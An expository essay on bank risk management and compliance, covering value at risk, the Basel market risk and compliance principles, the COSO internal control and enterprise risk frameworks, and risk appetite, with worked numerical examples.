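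The first weakness can be serious. With a daily volatility of 1 percent, a normal distribution implies that prices will fall by 5 percent or more in a day about once in 14,000 years. On October 19, 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20 percent. Correlations can change just as suddenly. If the two $50 million positions in the earlier example start to move together, their combined VaR rises from $1.65 million to $2.33 million, and the benefit of diversification disappears. The Committee observed that correlations came close to their extremes for days at a time during the 1987 crash and the fall in bond prices in early 1994.

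VaR also does not measure how bad the worst 1 percent of outcomes could be. Suppose a trader receives $1 million for accepting a 0.5 percent chance of having to pay $300 million the next day. The trade loses $500,000 on average, but its one-day VaR at 99 percent is zero because the probability of the large loss is below 1 percent. A VaR limit would not stop a trader from making such a trade. For this reason, the current Basel standard bases the capital charge on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. That is an improvement, but a bank still has to estimate those cases from limited data.

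The 1996 amendment also required stress tests, in which a bank estimates what it would lose in a particular disaster, such as a repeat of the 1987 crash, however unlikely it seems. The bank does not have to estimate the probability of the disaster, but it does have to think of the right disaster to test.

### Independence as a condition

When a bank's own model determines how much capital it needs, the bank has an incentive to prefer a model that produces low figures. Traders have the same incentive if VaR limits the size of their positions. In 2012, for example, JPMorgan adopted a new model that roughly halved the VaR of a portfolio shortly before that portfolio lost billions of dollars.

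The Basel Committee therefore allowed a bank to use its own model only if it had a risk control unit independent of its trading units. The Committee's *Market Risk Amendment* (2005), an updated text of the 1996 rules, made this unit responsible for designing and running the bank's risk management system. The unit had to report directly to senior management. Every day it had to report on the model's output and compare the bank's exposure with its trading limits. Managers with enough authority to make traders reduce their positions had to review these reports, and internal auditors had to review the work of both the traders and the unit.

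This gave risk management much stronger regulatory backing than the 1994 guidelines had. In principle, a bank could avoid the condition by using the Committee's standard formula, but the US agencies did not offer that alternative in their final rule. From January 1998, American banks with large trading businesses therefore had to use their own models and have an independent unit. But the amendment covered only market risk, and it did not require a CRO, an independent review of ordinary lending, or a veto over trades.

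The condition still applies, although VaR is no longer used to set the capital charge. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current standard, describes the risk control unit in almost the same words. However, it requires a separate unit to validate the model, a task the 2005 text gave to the unit that designed it.

### What chief risk officers did with the numbers

These rules specified what a risk control unit should produce, but banks used the results in different ways. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) examined two banks in detail and drew on 53 further interviews with risk management staff at five others between 2001 and 2010. It found that risk functions had different "calculative cultures", meaning attitudes to what models can do. Quantitative enthusiasts trusted the models and tried to measure as many risks as possible. Quantitative skeptics treated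 the figures as rough indications of where trouble might lie, and used them to start a discussion among senior managers.

The two attitudes gave risk managers different kinds of influence. One bank used risk figures in formal planning and to judge each unit's performance, much as Bankers Trust had, but its risk function stayed neutral when executives discussed strategy. The other bank relied less on the figures in formal planning, but its senior risk officers could influence which uncertainties the executives discussed. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes calls these roles the "strategic controller" and the "strategic advisor", and warns that people may expect one kind of risk function from a bank that has the other.

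Both roles have disadvantages. Suppose a desk has a VaR of $8 million and a limit of $10 million, but its bonds have barely changed in price for months because nobody is trading them. A controller who relies on the limit will find nothing wrong. An advisor may suspect that the bonds would be hard to sell and tell the chief executive, but has no breach to point to if the chief executive disagrees. A good CRO would presumably try to do both jobs. Mikes's evidence comes from only seven banks, and largely from risk staff describing their own work, so it is better evidence that these differences exist than of how common each type is.

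Borge himself came to doubt that the numbers had much influence. According to Risk.net's *Raroc pioneer now questions use of risk analytics*, he said Bankers Trust's chief executive had used RAROC to decide which businesses to invest in, but he saw little evidence that other banks used their risk tools this way.

### Losses that a bank can accept

Guill uses a five-year, $300 million loan to show how a risk manager thinks about an acceptable loss. The loan earns 0.23 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, or $690,000 a year. A week later, a derivatives trader offers to take over the risk of default for 0.18 points, or $540,000 a year. The bank could accept, keep $150,000 a year and use the freed capital elsewhere, or refuse and bear the risk itself. Either choice can be sensible, depending on how likely default is and what else the bank could do with the capital.

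This reasoning works only if the bank can estimate the loss, put a price on it, and survive it if it happens. Banks can often do this for an ordinary company loan, because they have records of many similar borrowers and a market in which to sell the risk. They are much less able to do it for a new product with no history, or for fraud by someone like Leeson, whose risks nobody had knowingly accepted. Even a high return cannot compensate a bank for a loss that would destroy it, because the bank would no longer exist to collect the return in later years.

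Where these conditions hold, refusing a risk can also be a mistake. In 1990 and 1991 Bankers Trust ran an advertisement that read "Not taking risk may be the biggest risk of all". But while a bank can pay a derivatives trader to take on the risk that a loan will default, it cannot pay the trader to take over its duty to obey the law.

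## Internal control and enterprise risk management in the COSO frameworks

American accountants treated obeying the law and avoiding losses as parts of one task, helping a company achieve its objectives. The best-known version of this approach comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body that five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives formed in 1985. The associations first sponsored a commission under James Treadway, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to study why companies published false accounts. COSO later wrote two frameworks for all kinds of organizations, one on internal control (1992, revised in 2013) and one on enterprise risk management (2004, revised in 2017).

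### Internal control

COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) defines internal control as a process that provides "reasonable assurance" that an organization will achieve its objectives. These objectives concern operations (running the business efficiently and protecting its assets), reporting (producing reliable reports) and compliance (obeying laws and regulations). One control can serve all three. If a second employee has to approve every large payment, a bank will probably lose less to fraud, keep more accurate books and break fewer laws.

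Suppose a bank is about to open a business that lets small companies send money abroad within minutes. It could apply the five components of internal control as follows:

| Component | What it covers | In the payments business |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Integrity, board oversight, lines of authority and incentives | The head of payments does not earn a bonus for volume alone |
| Risk assessment | What could stop the company from meeting its objectives, including fraud | Staff consider hijacked accounts, payments sent twice and recipients under sanctions |
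| Control activities | Approvals, checks and separation of duties | Software compares recipients with sanctions lists, and a second employee approves payments above $100,000 |
| Information and communication | Getting reliable information to the people who need it | The sanctions team learns of every change to the lists on the same day |
| Monitoring activities | Finding out whether the controls work, and reporting weaknesses | Auditors enter listed names as a test to see whether the software stops them |

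COSO divides these components into 17 principles. A company can call its internal control effective only if all five components and the relevant principles are "present and functioning" and the components work together. A company with a major deficiency in any component or relevant principle cannot make this claim. Even an effective system can fail, because managers can override controls and employees can collude to get around them. COSO also says that internal control requires judgment as well as adherence to procedures, because people must decide how much control is enough.

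Management has to set objectives before anyone can assess the risks to them. A bank's payments business, for example, might aim to deliver 99 percent of payments within ten minutes. COSO expects managers to consider whether their objectives are suitable, but it lists unsuitable objectives among the reasons a good control system may not help, as when a bank has excellent controls over a payments business it should not have opened.

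### Enterprise risk management

Enterprise risk management (ERM) starts earlier than internal control, when the company is still choosing its strategy. COSO's 2004 ERM framework kept the three kinds of objective from its internal control framework, added strategic objectives as a fourth, and reused parts of the older text. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) defines ERM as the "culture, capabilities, and practices" with which organizations manage risk as they create, preserve and realize value.

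The two frameworks also define risk differently. The internal control framework defines a risk as the possibility of an event that would "adversely affect" the company's objectives. By 2017 COSO had dropped the word "adversely" from its definition for ERM, so a risk can also be a chance to do better than planned. For example, unexpectedly high demand could bring the payments business more revenue or overwhelm its systems.

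The 2017 framework has 20 principles in five components, which the bank could apply like this:

| Component | What it covers | In the payments business |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and culture | Who oversees risk, and what behavior the company expects | The board assigns a committee to oversee the new business |
| Strategy and objective-setting | How much risk to accept, and which strategy to choose | The board compares a launch in 40 countries with one in 12 |
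| Performance | Identifying, ranking and responding to risks, and viewing them together | Risk managers notice that payments and credit cards depend on the same data center |
| Review and revision | Whether changes call for a different approach | The bank reconsiders the launch if fraud exceeds 0.1 percent of payments |
| Information, communication and reporting | Sharing what people need to know about risk | The board learns each quarter what has changed |

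Say the launch in 40 countries would earn $30 million in an average year but could lose $90 million in a bad one, because the bank would depend on local agents it hardly knows. A launch in 12 countries through established banks would earn $14 million on average and could lose $25 million. The board's risk appetite is the amount and types of risk it has decided in advance to take. If that appetite allows a new business to lose at most $50 million in a year, the board should choose 12 countries or openly change its appetite.

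The board also has to consider the bank as a whole. A data center failure might cost the payments business $10 million and the card business $45 million on the same day. The total of $55 million would not appear in either business's own figures.

The bank uses internal control to check whether it can run the service reliably, account for it accurately and stay within the law. It uses ERM to decide whether to offer the service, in which countries, and how large a possible loss to accept. Both apply to sanctions, since internal control covers the software that screens recipients and ERM covers the decision to avoid countries where the bank cannot identify recipients.

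COSO has applied both frameworks to artificial intelligence. Its 2021 publication used the ERM framework to guide companies adopting AI, according to TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*. RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026) explains that COSO applied the 17 principles of internal control to generative AI in 2026. A bank would mainly need ERM when deciding whether a model should answer its customers, and it would need controls over the errors of any model it already relied on to prepare its accounts.

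### How internal control entered banking

Congress brought internal control into banking law after well over a thousand American banks and savings institutions had failed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 required managers of larger banks to report every year on whether their controls over financial reporting were effective and whether the bank had obeyed certain laws, such as limits on loans to insiders. An outside auditor had to examine the managers' statements about the controls. Managers needed a standard for judging whether controls were effective, and COSO published one in 1992.

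The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 extended a similar duty to public companies in every industry. The SEC required managers to use a recognized framework. It did not insist on COSO's, but most American companies chose it. Both laws mainly concerned the accuracy of accounts, so a bank could make reckless loans and still largely comply if it reported them correctly.

Banks in other countries encountered similar ideas in the Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998). The Committee's earlier guidance had dealt with controls over particular activities, such as derivatives trading, but the 1998 paper covered all of a bank's activities, on and off its balance sheet. Its three kinds of objective and five elements closely matched COSO's. The Committee also distinguished the risk assessment required for internal control from risk management, which it associated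 more with choosing strategies that offer the best return for their risk.

The Committee blurred that boundary. Its 2011 principles on operational risk, which Better Regulation reproduces, use COSO's names for the five components of internal control and call them "integral to the risk management process". The Committee still listed the 1998 paper as a reference for supervisors in Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024), part of its core principles for banking supervision. In its 2026 draft collection, the Committee drew on the paper for the chapter on corporate governance. It grouped compliance with internal audit under "Internal audit and control" and gave risk management a separate module. This may only be a way of organizing the text, but it fits the older view that compliance is a purpose of internal control.

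COSO's risk framework has not had the same legal support. IAS Plus' *COSO's Updated ERM Framework* describes adoption of the 2017 edition as voluntary, and bank supervisors wrote their own requirements for risk management. COSO has no power to impose its work. In May 2025, it published a draft corporate governance framework with the National Association of Corporate Directors, aimed mainly at US public companies. DLA Piper's *A principles-based model for modern governance* (2025) noted that the draft was not a regulatory proposal, but COSO still withdrew it in July to consider "extensive feedback", according to *COSO Draft Corporate Governance Framework Withdrawn* (2025). The following March, COSO (2026) issued twelve principles for boards and called them "directional and illustrative, not prescriptive".

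### Applying the risk framework to compliance

Risk managers had long worked from COSO's ERM framework, and compliance officers from the federal sentencing guidelines, as JD Supra's *Compliance Perspectives* observed. Much of the development of compliance programs came before COSO's first ERM framework, and nobody had designed them to fit it. In November 2020 COSO tried to join compliance and ERM with *Compliance Risk Management*, guidance written by an association of compliance officers. It explains what a compliance program should do under each of the 20 principles of ERM. It covers violations of regulations, contracts, professional standards and a company's own policies, as well as the crimes that concern the sentencing guidelines.

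The most useful change is probably that COSO wants the head of compliance to join discussions of strategy before the company commits itself. In the payments example, the head of compliance could warn the board that agents in many of the 40 countries do not check their customers properly. If the warning came after the launch, compliance officers would have to design checks for agents whom the bank could barely supervise. COSO notes that outside contractors are harder to oversee than employees and often have less reason to follow the rules.

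COSO also wants compliance officers to review business targets, because a target can encourage people to break the law. In its example, a factory's aggressive production goals could lead staff to cut corners on quality control and inspections. A target for new payments customers could also lead sales staff to skip identity checks.

Compliance officers should then rank their risks by how much each threatens the company's objectives, and monitor the highest-ranked risks most. The likely fine is a poor measure of that threat. A fire code violation might bring a small penalty, but COSO points out that the consequences could be enormous if people died in a fire.

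COSO estimates that perhaps two or three of a company's ten most serious compliance risks would also be among its ten most serious risks overall. It still expects the compliance program to identify and manage every compliance risk, including those too small for the company-wide list. This is partly because small risks can become serious by weakening the company's culture of compliance. The term "risk appetite" alarmed compliance officers, who feared it meant accepting violations. COSO replied that when discussing risk appetite, boards should consider only violations they cannot be sure of preventing, not violations they already know about.

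COSO's guidance joined the methods of compliance and risk management without merging the departments. COSO prefers a compliance function that is separate from other functions and reports to the board, though it accepts that compliance officers can work effectively within a legal or risk department. It states no such preference for risk management in its 2017 framework, where it writes that enterprise risk management (ERM) "is not a function or department". That makes sense for a small company in which every manager weighs risks, but it is less helpful to a large bank that needs to know who can object when a profitable business wants to take too much risk.

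### Documents and decisions

The main criticism of ERM is that companies turned it into a documentation exercise. Staff listed risks, scored them and colored them red, yellow or green on a chart, while executives made the important decisions outside this process. The accounting scholar Michael Power made an influential version of this argument about banks after the financial crisis.

COSO responded in 2017 partly by saying that companies had misunderstood the 2004 framework. It wrote that ERM is "more than a risk listing" and "not a checklist". The 2017 revision also gave strategy a larger role. COSO observed that companies usually considered only what might go wrong with a strategy they had already chosen, and said they should also ask whether the strategy fits their mission and what risks each alternative would bring. Financial Executives International's *COSO From Cube to Helix* describes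 the revision as a move from preserving value to helping create it.

Many American companies treated enterprise risk management as more internal control work, and misunderstanding seems too simple an explanation. COSO had built its 2004 risk management framework partly from its text on internal control, and published it just as these companies were documenting their controls for the first reports under Sarbanes–Oxley.

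The revision does not seem to have solved the problem. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), which COSO commissioned, describes a fictional but familiar director who receives a chart, a list of 25 top risks and a vague paragraph on risk appetite before a meeting, and still has to ask what has changed and what the company wants from her. The paper says that risk management can become a "paperwork exercise", especially when employees do not feel safe raising concerns. In its survey of risk leaders and practitioners, 98 percent thought ERM should play a more strategic role, which mostly shows that they are dissatisfied with their present influence. *New COSO ERM guidance* (Marks, 2026), written from outside COSO, similarly complains that too much risk management is about "managing a list of risks" rather than managing the business.

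Luttenton and colleagues propose that a document should change a decision, trigger an action, make clear who is responsible, or fulfill a regulatory requirement. For the payments business, a useful report would state the level of fraud at which the bank will stop adding countries and who is responsible for stopping the expansion. But the exception for regulatory requirements is large for banks. A bank that wants a lower fine for its compliance program, or directors who want a court to dismiss a claim of failed oversight, need records of what people checked and when. In its 2020 guidance, COSO tells boards to document their oversight of compliance in the minutes. A compliance file can therefore be valuable as evidence even if it never changed a decision, while a list of business risks that changed nothing was probably not worth the time spent on it.

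## Compliance risk and the independent compliance function in the 2005 Basel paper

In April 2005 the Basel Committee published *Compliance and the compliance function in banks*, which remains its main text on the subject. The paper sets out ten principles on who should manage compliance and how independent they should be. COSO, which wrote for companies of every kind, mostly let them decide which department should do this work. Under the Basel principles, compliance officers should be independent of the business and separate from internal audit, but they may work inside a risk management department.

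### From the draft to the final text

The Committee's Task Force on Accounting Issues, whose members came from central banks and supervisors in 13 countries, prepared the principles. Its chairman was Arnold Schilder of the Dutch central bank, who later headed the international board that sets auditing standards. The Committee had already treated compliance as one purpose of internal control, a subject accountants knew well, which may explain why an accounting group prepared the paper.

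The Basel Committee's *The compliance function in banks* (2003) was a draft for public comment. In it the Committee explained why compliance deserved a paper of its own. Banks had always had to obey the law, but in the previous few years they had begun to manage compliance more formally, and it had become "a distinct risk management discipline". The Committee changed the draft a good deal before it published the final version:

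| | Draft, October 2003 | Final text, April 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 11 | 10 |
| Rules that count | All applicable laws, regulations, codes of conduct and standards of good practice | Laws, rules, self-regulatory standards and codes that apply to the bank's banking activities |
| Financial losses that count | Any | Material ones |
| Whom compliance staff report to | The head of compliance, in every case | A business manager is acceptable if they also report to the head of compliance |
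| Where they may work | In one department or spread across the business lines | Also in an operational risk or general risk management group |

Most of these changes gave banks more freedom. The Committee also added that a bank could follow other sound practices if these made its compliance function effective. The Committee did not post the comments it received, so it is hard to know who asked for which changes, but banks that already had compliance officers in several departments had an obvious reason to object to the draft.

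A few changes, however, added to the draft's recommendations. Under the draft, banks were to tell their supervisor when the head of compliance left. Under the final text, they should give the reasons as well, and tell the supervisor when a new head takes over. The Committee also recommended that compliance officers sit on any bank committee that approves new products.

### What counts as compliance risk

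The Basel Committee defines compliance risk as the risk that a bank will suffer legal or regulatory sanctions, material financial loss or damage to its reputation if it fails to follow the laws, rules, standards and codes of conduct that apply to its banking activities.

Legislators and supervisors write some of the rules, but the Committee also includes market conventions, industry associations' codes and the bank's own code for its staff. The rules typically deal with conflicts of interest, fair treatment of customers, suitable advice, market conduct and money laundering. The Committee's draft said they might extend to employment law, but the final definition is limited to rules that apply to a bank's banking activities. A bank that illegally underpays its cleaners does not clearly break such a rule, so the problem may belong to the personnel department.

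The losses that count are all the bank's own. Suppose a bank sells a savings product linked to share prices to 10,000 retirees, in breach of a rule that its advice must suit the customer, and each of them loses $3,000. The customers lose $30 million, but the bank loses nothing unless someone finds out. If a regulator did, it would order the bank to repay the customers and fine it another $20 million. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the bank's expected loss is

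10% × ($30 million + $20 million) = $5 million.

Suppose the same bank has also filed thousands of routine reports late. Nobody was harmed, but the bank is certain to pay a $6 million fine. If the bank ranks its compliance risks by its own expected loss, the late reports will rank above the retirees' case.

The Committee did not tell banks to rank risks this way. It expected them to obey the rule on suitable advice, which exists to protect customers, so a compliance officer who finds the unsuitable sales should object however small the chance of discovery. But the Committee also wanted the compliance program to be "risk-based", with officers looking hardest where they think the risk is greatest. If an officer has to choose between the two files, the definition of compliance risk gives little reason to choose the retirees' file.

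### Conduct that breaks no law

The Basel Committee wanted compliance officers to look beyond the law. Its 2005 paper asked banks to observe "the spirit as well as the letter of the law". It also warned that a bank that ignores how its actions affect shareholders, customers, employees and markets may badly damage its reputation "even if no law has been broken". Neither statement was in the draft. The Committee kept the draft's observation that the rules compliance officers deal with are likely to go beyond what is legally binding.

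Another addition concerned banks that knowingly take part in transactions meant to help customers avoid regulatory or financial reporting requirements. The Committee may have been thinking of Enron, though it named no case. In July 2003, Citigroup and JPMorgan had settled with the SEC over deals that made Enron's borrowing look like cash from its operations.

Some invented cases show how far the definition reaches:

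| What the bank does | Does it break a rule? | Is this a compliance risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores suspicious transfers that it must report by law | Yes, a law | Yes |
| Lets analysts recommend shares they own, which only its own code forbids | Yes, a code of conduct | Yes, if it could bring a penalty, a material loss or damage to reputation |
| Helps a client keep debt out of its accounts through a technically legal deal | Perhaps only the spirit of one | Yes, according to the Committee's warning about such transactions |
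| Closes the last bank branch in a poor town | No | Probably not, even if newspapers criticize the bank |
| Lends too much to copper producers, but within legal limits | No | No |

The branch closure is hard to classify. It might well damage the bank's reputation, and the bank may have failed to consider its customers, which the Committee warned against. But the definition only covers losses that result from a failure to comply, and no law or code requires the bank to keep the branch open. The closure arguably violates the "broader standards of integrity and ethical conduct" that the Committee says the rules are likely to include, but if so, almost anything that embarrasses a bank could become a compliance risk, and the definition would no longer exclude much.

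If the bank promises in its internal code to "serve every community fairly", the closure may break the code and become a compliance risk. A bank with a demanding code can therefore have more compliance risk than a bank with a minimal one, even though both behave the same way. This gives a cautious bank a reason to write a vague or modest code. The laws and industry codes that apply to both banks limit the problem but do not remove it.

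A bank may sell a product in a foreign country that its home country would forbid. The Committee asked such banks to have procedures to identify and assess the possible damage to their reputation, even though the product is legal where they sell it and the sale might break no code. This request is part of the principle on cross-border compliance, so the Committee evidently thought that compliance should cover some reputational risks even without a violation. It did not extend this idea to lawful lending that might ruin the bank.

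### The four elements of independence

In the 2003 draft, the Basel Committee said that the compliance function should be independent "from the business activities of the bank". The final principle says only that it should be independent, and the Basel Committee then explains that this involves four things:

1. Formal status. A written document, which all staff should receive, sets out the function's responsibilities and its rights, including the right to go directly to the board.
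2. A head of compliance, who coordinates the management of compliance risk across the bank. This person need not be a member of senior management, but should not run a business. A head who is not a senior manager should report to one who does not run a business either.
3. No conflicts of interest. The Committee prefers compliance staff to do nothing else, though it allows exceptions in small banks, small units and local subsidiaries. Their pay should not depend on the results of the business they check.
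4. Access to information and people. Compliance staff may speak to any employee and see any file they need. They may investigate possible breaches on their own initiative, and bring in outside experts if appropriate.

Each of these safeguards addresses a way a business could silence a compliance officer. A sales manager who controls an officer's bonus and access to files can punish an unwelcome report or prevent the officer from writing it. Telling the supervisor why a head of compliance has left makes it riskier for a bank to dismiss one for uncovering problems.

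The safeguard on compliance officers' pay is weaker in a bank that earns most of its profit from one business. The Committee thought it generally acceptable for their pay to depend on the profits of the bank as a whole. In a bank with ten businesses of similar size, delaying one product will hardly affect an officer's bonus. But if a single business earns 70 percent of the profit, a bonus linked to the whole bank is not very different from one linked to that business.

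Compliance officers can be independent and still work closely with the business, which the Committee encouraged so that they would hear about problems early. They may even sit in a business unit and report to its manager. An officer on the trading floor will probably learn more than one in another building, but may also find it harder to criticize colleagues. The second reporting line, to the head of compliance, gives the officer someone else to turn to.

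The Committee gave compliance officers no power to stop a transaction. They can investigate, report to senior management without fear of retaliation, and bypass senior management to reach the board when this seems necessary, but managers and directors decide what to do next. The draft listed the ability to "robustly challenge others in the organisation on compliance issues" among the personal qualities that compliance staff need. The final text mentions only suitable "professional and personal qualities". The change may have been made only to shorten the text, but it gives banks less encouragement to hire compliance staff who will challenge others.

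### Advising, assessing, testing and reporting

The compliance function's overall role is to help senior managers manage compliance risk. Senior managers remain responsible for managing it, and the board remains responsible for overseeing them. Compliance officers could help in this way with the savings product for retirees, for example, if the bank involved them from the start.

The officers first advise senior managers on the law, including any recent changes to the rules on suitable advice. They assess the product before the bank launches it and might notice that the planned sales bonus would tempt staff to sell it to people who will soon need their money. They then write guidance for the sales staff and train them.

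Once sales begin, compliance officers monitor them. The Basel Committee suggests that they look for ways to measure compliance risk, such as tracking customer complaints or irregular trading and payments. Officers can use a rise in complaints to decide what to investigate, though it does not prove that anyone broke a rule.

Compliance officers also have to test whether staff follow the rules. The draft called for "regular and comprehensive" assessment and testing, while the final text calls for "sufficient and representative" testing, so a bank can check a sample. If a bank has made 10,000 sales and the officers find that 18 of 200 randomly chosen customers (9 percent) should not have bought the product, the best estimate is 900 unsuitable sales in all. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a sample of this size is about 4 percentage points, so the true number probably lies between 500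 and 1,300.

The head of compliance reports regularly to senior management on these results, the breaches behind them, and the measures the bank has taken or should take. If the failure is material, senior management should promptly tell the board or one of its committees. In this case the bank might stop the bonus, review all 10,000 files and compensate the customers.

A risk manager could use the same sampling method to estimate how many mortgage files contain errors. The risk manager and the compliance officer would differ more in how they respond to the result. If the errors cost less than preventing them would, the risk manager might reasonably recommend doing nothing. The Committee, however, asks compliance officers to promptly follow up any deficiency in the bank's procedures, and senior managers to ensure that breaches of the compliance policy lead to corrective or disciplinary action.

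### Compliance inside the risk department

The Basel Committee insisted that compliance and internal audit be separate because auditors review the work of compliance officers. Both functions test whether staff follow the rules, so the Committee wanted banks to put in writing which function does which tests.

The 2005 Basel paper was much less strict about separating compliance from risk management. It noted that some banks might want to organize compliance within their operational risk function, because compliance risk and operational risk are closely related, while others might prefer two functions that cooperate. The paper stated no preference. Its only condition was that a bank organize compliance in a way that fits its own strategy and structures for managing risk.

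Operational and compliance risk overlap, since most fines count as operational losses. But the Committee's 2004 capital rules excluded damage to reputation from operational risk, while the 2005 paper's definition of compliance risk includes it. A compliance officer in an operational risk group would therefore still have to deal with reputational damage that the group's loss figures do not cover.

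The rules on reporting lines suggest that the Basel Committee was mainly worried about pressure from business units. A compliance officer in a trading unit must also report to the head of compliance. An officer in an independent support unit, such as the legal or risk management department, may not need to, as long as the unit cooperates closely with the head of compliance. In the draft, by contrast, the Committee had wanted all compliance staff to report to the head of compliance. It had also wanted "another independent function" to carry out any compliance duty that the compliance function did not.

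In its tenth and last principle, which is about outsourcing, the Committee said that banks should regard compliance as "a core risk management activity". A bank may hire outsiders for particular compliance tasks, but the head of compliance must oversee them, and the board and senior management remain responsible. The Committee probably used "core" mainly to mean that compliance was too important to hand over entirely, not that it was a branch of risk management.

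Still, the wording fits the rest of the text. The Committee repeatedly refers to compliance and the bank's "other risk management functions", which implies that compliance is one of them. It also moved the phrase about a core activity from the draft's explanatory notes into the principle itself. So in 2005 the Committee saw compliance as a specialized kind of risk management that needed its own head and protections, but not necessarily its own department.

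### The principles since 2005

The Basel Committee's program for checking whether members have adopted its standards does not cover guidelines, such as the compliance principles. In 2008, however, the Committee published a survey of how 21 jurisdictions had implemented the principles, and the Federal Reserve endorsed them for American banks the same year. Such a survey is better evidence of what countries ask of banks than of whether compliance officers can act independently when a profitable business is at stake.

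The Committee did not revise the text for two decades. In its 2026 draft of consolidated guidelines, the 2005 paper is the only source for the chapter on compliance. The Basel Committee's *Compliance functions* (2026) has eight principles instead of ten solely because the Committee merged three principles on senior management into one. In the merger, the Committee dropped the general statement that senior management is responsible for managing compliance risk effectively, but kept the specific duties to write a policy, enforce it and set up a compliance function.

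The clearest addition in the later text is a sentence calling an independent compliance function "a key component of the bank's second line of defence". The 2005 paper did not mention lines of defense, but the new label changes little. The later text still allows a bank to place parts of compliance within a risk management group, and it keeps the principle that compliance is a core risk management activity.

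Two smaller edits could matter more than the Committee intended. The draft definition of compliance risk no longer limits the relevant rules to those that apply to "banking activities", so read literally, it might cover a bank that underpays its cleaners. The draft also omits the words "on its own initiative" from the passages on access to staff and records and on work across the bank's departments, which could make it easier for a manager to argue that compliance officers should wait for a request. Both changes are probably accidents of shortening, since the Basel Committee (2026) intended no new expectations and one sentence about cooperation with the head of compliance appears twice in a row.

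The Basel Committee acknowledged that some draft chapters might not match its members' current views, and asked which topics it should review more thoroughly. According to the Bank of Japan, it published a further consultation on technical revisions along with the final collection. The chapter on corporate governance, which describes the risk management function, draws partly on principles that the Committee rewrote in 2015, after the financial crisis. The Committee has not rewritten its compliance principles in the same way.

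## Risk appetite, and whether a bank can have one for breaking rules

A bank's board can decide how much money it is willing to lose on bad loans, but not how many laws it is willing to break. This is probably the strongest argument for keeping compliance and risk management apart, and the Federal Reserve made a version of it in 2008. The argument is harder to apply than it sounds, because a bank that checks millions of payments for crime has to accept that it will miss some of it.

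### From the board's appetite to a desk's limit

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, found that banks and supervisors used the same terms differently, so it published common definitions in *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). Risk capacity is the most risk a bank can take before it breaches its capital and liquidity requirements, overstretches its systems and staff, or fails in its obligations to customers and others. Risk appetite is the risk the bank's board decides in advance to take, and it must stay within that capacity. Risk limits are the numbers that divide this appetite among businesses and types of risk.

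Suppose a bank has $20 billion of capital and must keep at least $14 billion, so it has the capacity to lose $6 billion. Its appetite could become a limit for currency traders as follows:

1. The board decides that the bank should lose no more than $3 billion, even in a severe recession.
2. The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer divide this into $2 billion for lending, $600 million for trading and $400 million for operational losses.
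3. They split the trading figure into $300 million for bonds, $200 million for currencies and $100 million for shares.
4. Risk managers turn the currency desk's $200 million into limits they can check every day, such as a value at risk of $8 million and a maximum position of $1 billion in any one currency.

If the currency desk later finds a good opportunity and wants another $50 million, the bank can take it from the bond desk and still risk only $600 million on trading. The Financial Stability Board expressly allows for such exchanges.

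### The Federal Reserve's argument

The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Risk Management Programs and Oversight at Large Banking Organizations* (2008), the letter that endorsed the Basel compliance principles, contrasted compliance risk with market and credit risk. The argument has three parts:

- A bank can set limits on market and credit risk that reflect the board's appetite, divide them among its businesses, and have independent staff monitor them.
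- Compliance risk "does not lend itself to similar processes", partly because a bank must obey the rules that apply to it.
- Measures of compliance risk are often less meaningful when a bank adds them up or follows them over time.

The Federal Reserve concluded that large, complex banks need a firmwide compliance function. It thought that banks should manage compliance on the same basic principles as their other risks, but it prescribed no particular structure and did not conclude that the compliance function must be separate from risk management.

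Under the Federal Reserve's letter, however, either the central compliance function or senior managers without business responsibilities should settle disputes when compliance staff report partly to a business. The 2005 Basel paper had not given compliance officers this authority. The Federal Reserve kept all of these provisions when it revised the letter in October 2025.

### Limits on other risks

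The claim about market and credit risk is largely right, but some of the other risks that risk managers oversee are also hard to divide into limits. For example, a board cannot sensibly give each business a yearly allowance of cyberattacks. The British bank Standard Chartered wrote in its *Risk review and Capital review*, part of its annual report for 2025, that both cyber incidents and breaches of the law "cannot be entirely avoided".

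A bank's risk appetite statement also covers compliance. The Financial Stability Board wants it to address money laundering and misconduct, and the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) suggests doing so with qualitative statements. For example, a board might write that the bank will avoid countries where it cannot identify its customers. This is a decision about risk, even though the bank does not allocate shares of it to individual desks.

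### Measures that do not add up

Suppose that in one month a bank files 40 reports late, discriminates against three borrowers and makes one payment to a sanctioned company. The next month it files 30 reports late, discriminates against nobody and makes five payments to sanctioned companies. Total breaches have fallen from 44 to 35, but the bank's position is probably worse. Losses on bonds and currencies are easier to combine because both are measured in dollars. A bank could convert its breaches into expected fines, but this would undercount harm to customers, as with the savings product sold to retirees.

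Trends can also mislead. Alerts about suspicious payments may fall because there is less crime, or because someone has set the software to produce fewer of them. Mark Olson, then a Federal Reserve governor, warned in his 2006 speech *Enterprise-Wide Compliance-Risk Management* that a low number of losses should not be the only factor in assessing a risk.

A month later, Olson (2006) was more hopeful in *Compliance Risk Management in a Diversified Environment*. Large banks had begun to collect compliance data on individual transactions, and he expected this to make compliance risk easier to measure and control. The weakness of the measures may therefore be temporary, but even with a perfect count of violations, a board would still have to decide how many it should accept.

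### A law that leaves room for judgment

The argument's most important claim is that banks must obey the rules. Money laundering is a good test of this claim because the law does not require a bank to catch every criminal. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and have a program "reasonably designed" to ensure that they comply. In 2020 Congress directed that these programs also be "risk-based", as Mondaq noted. A bank should therefore put more effort into customers and transactions that are more likely to involve crime, and less into others.

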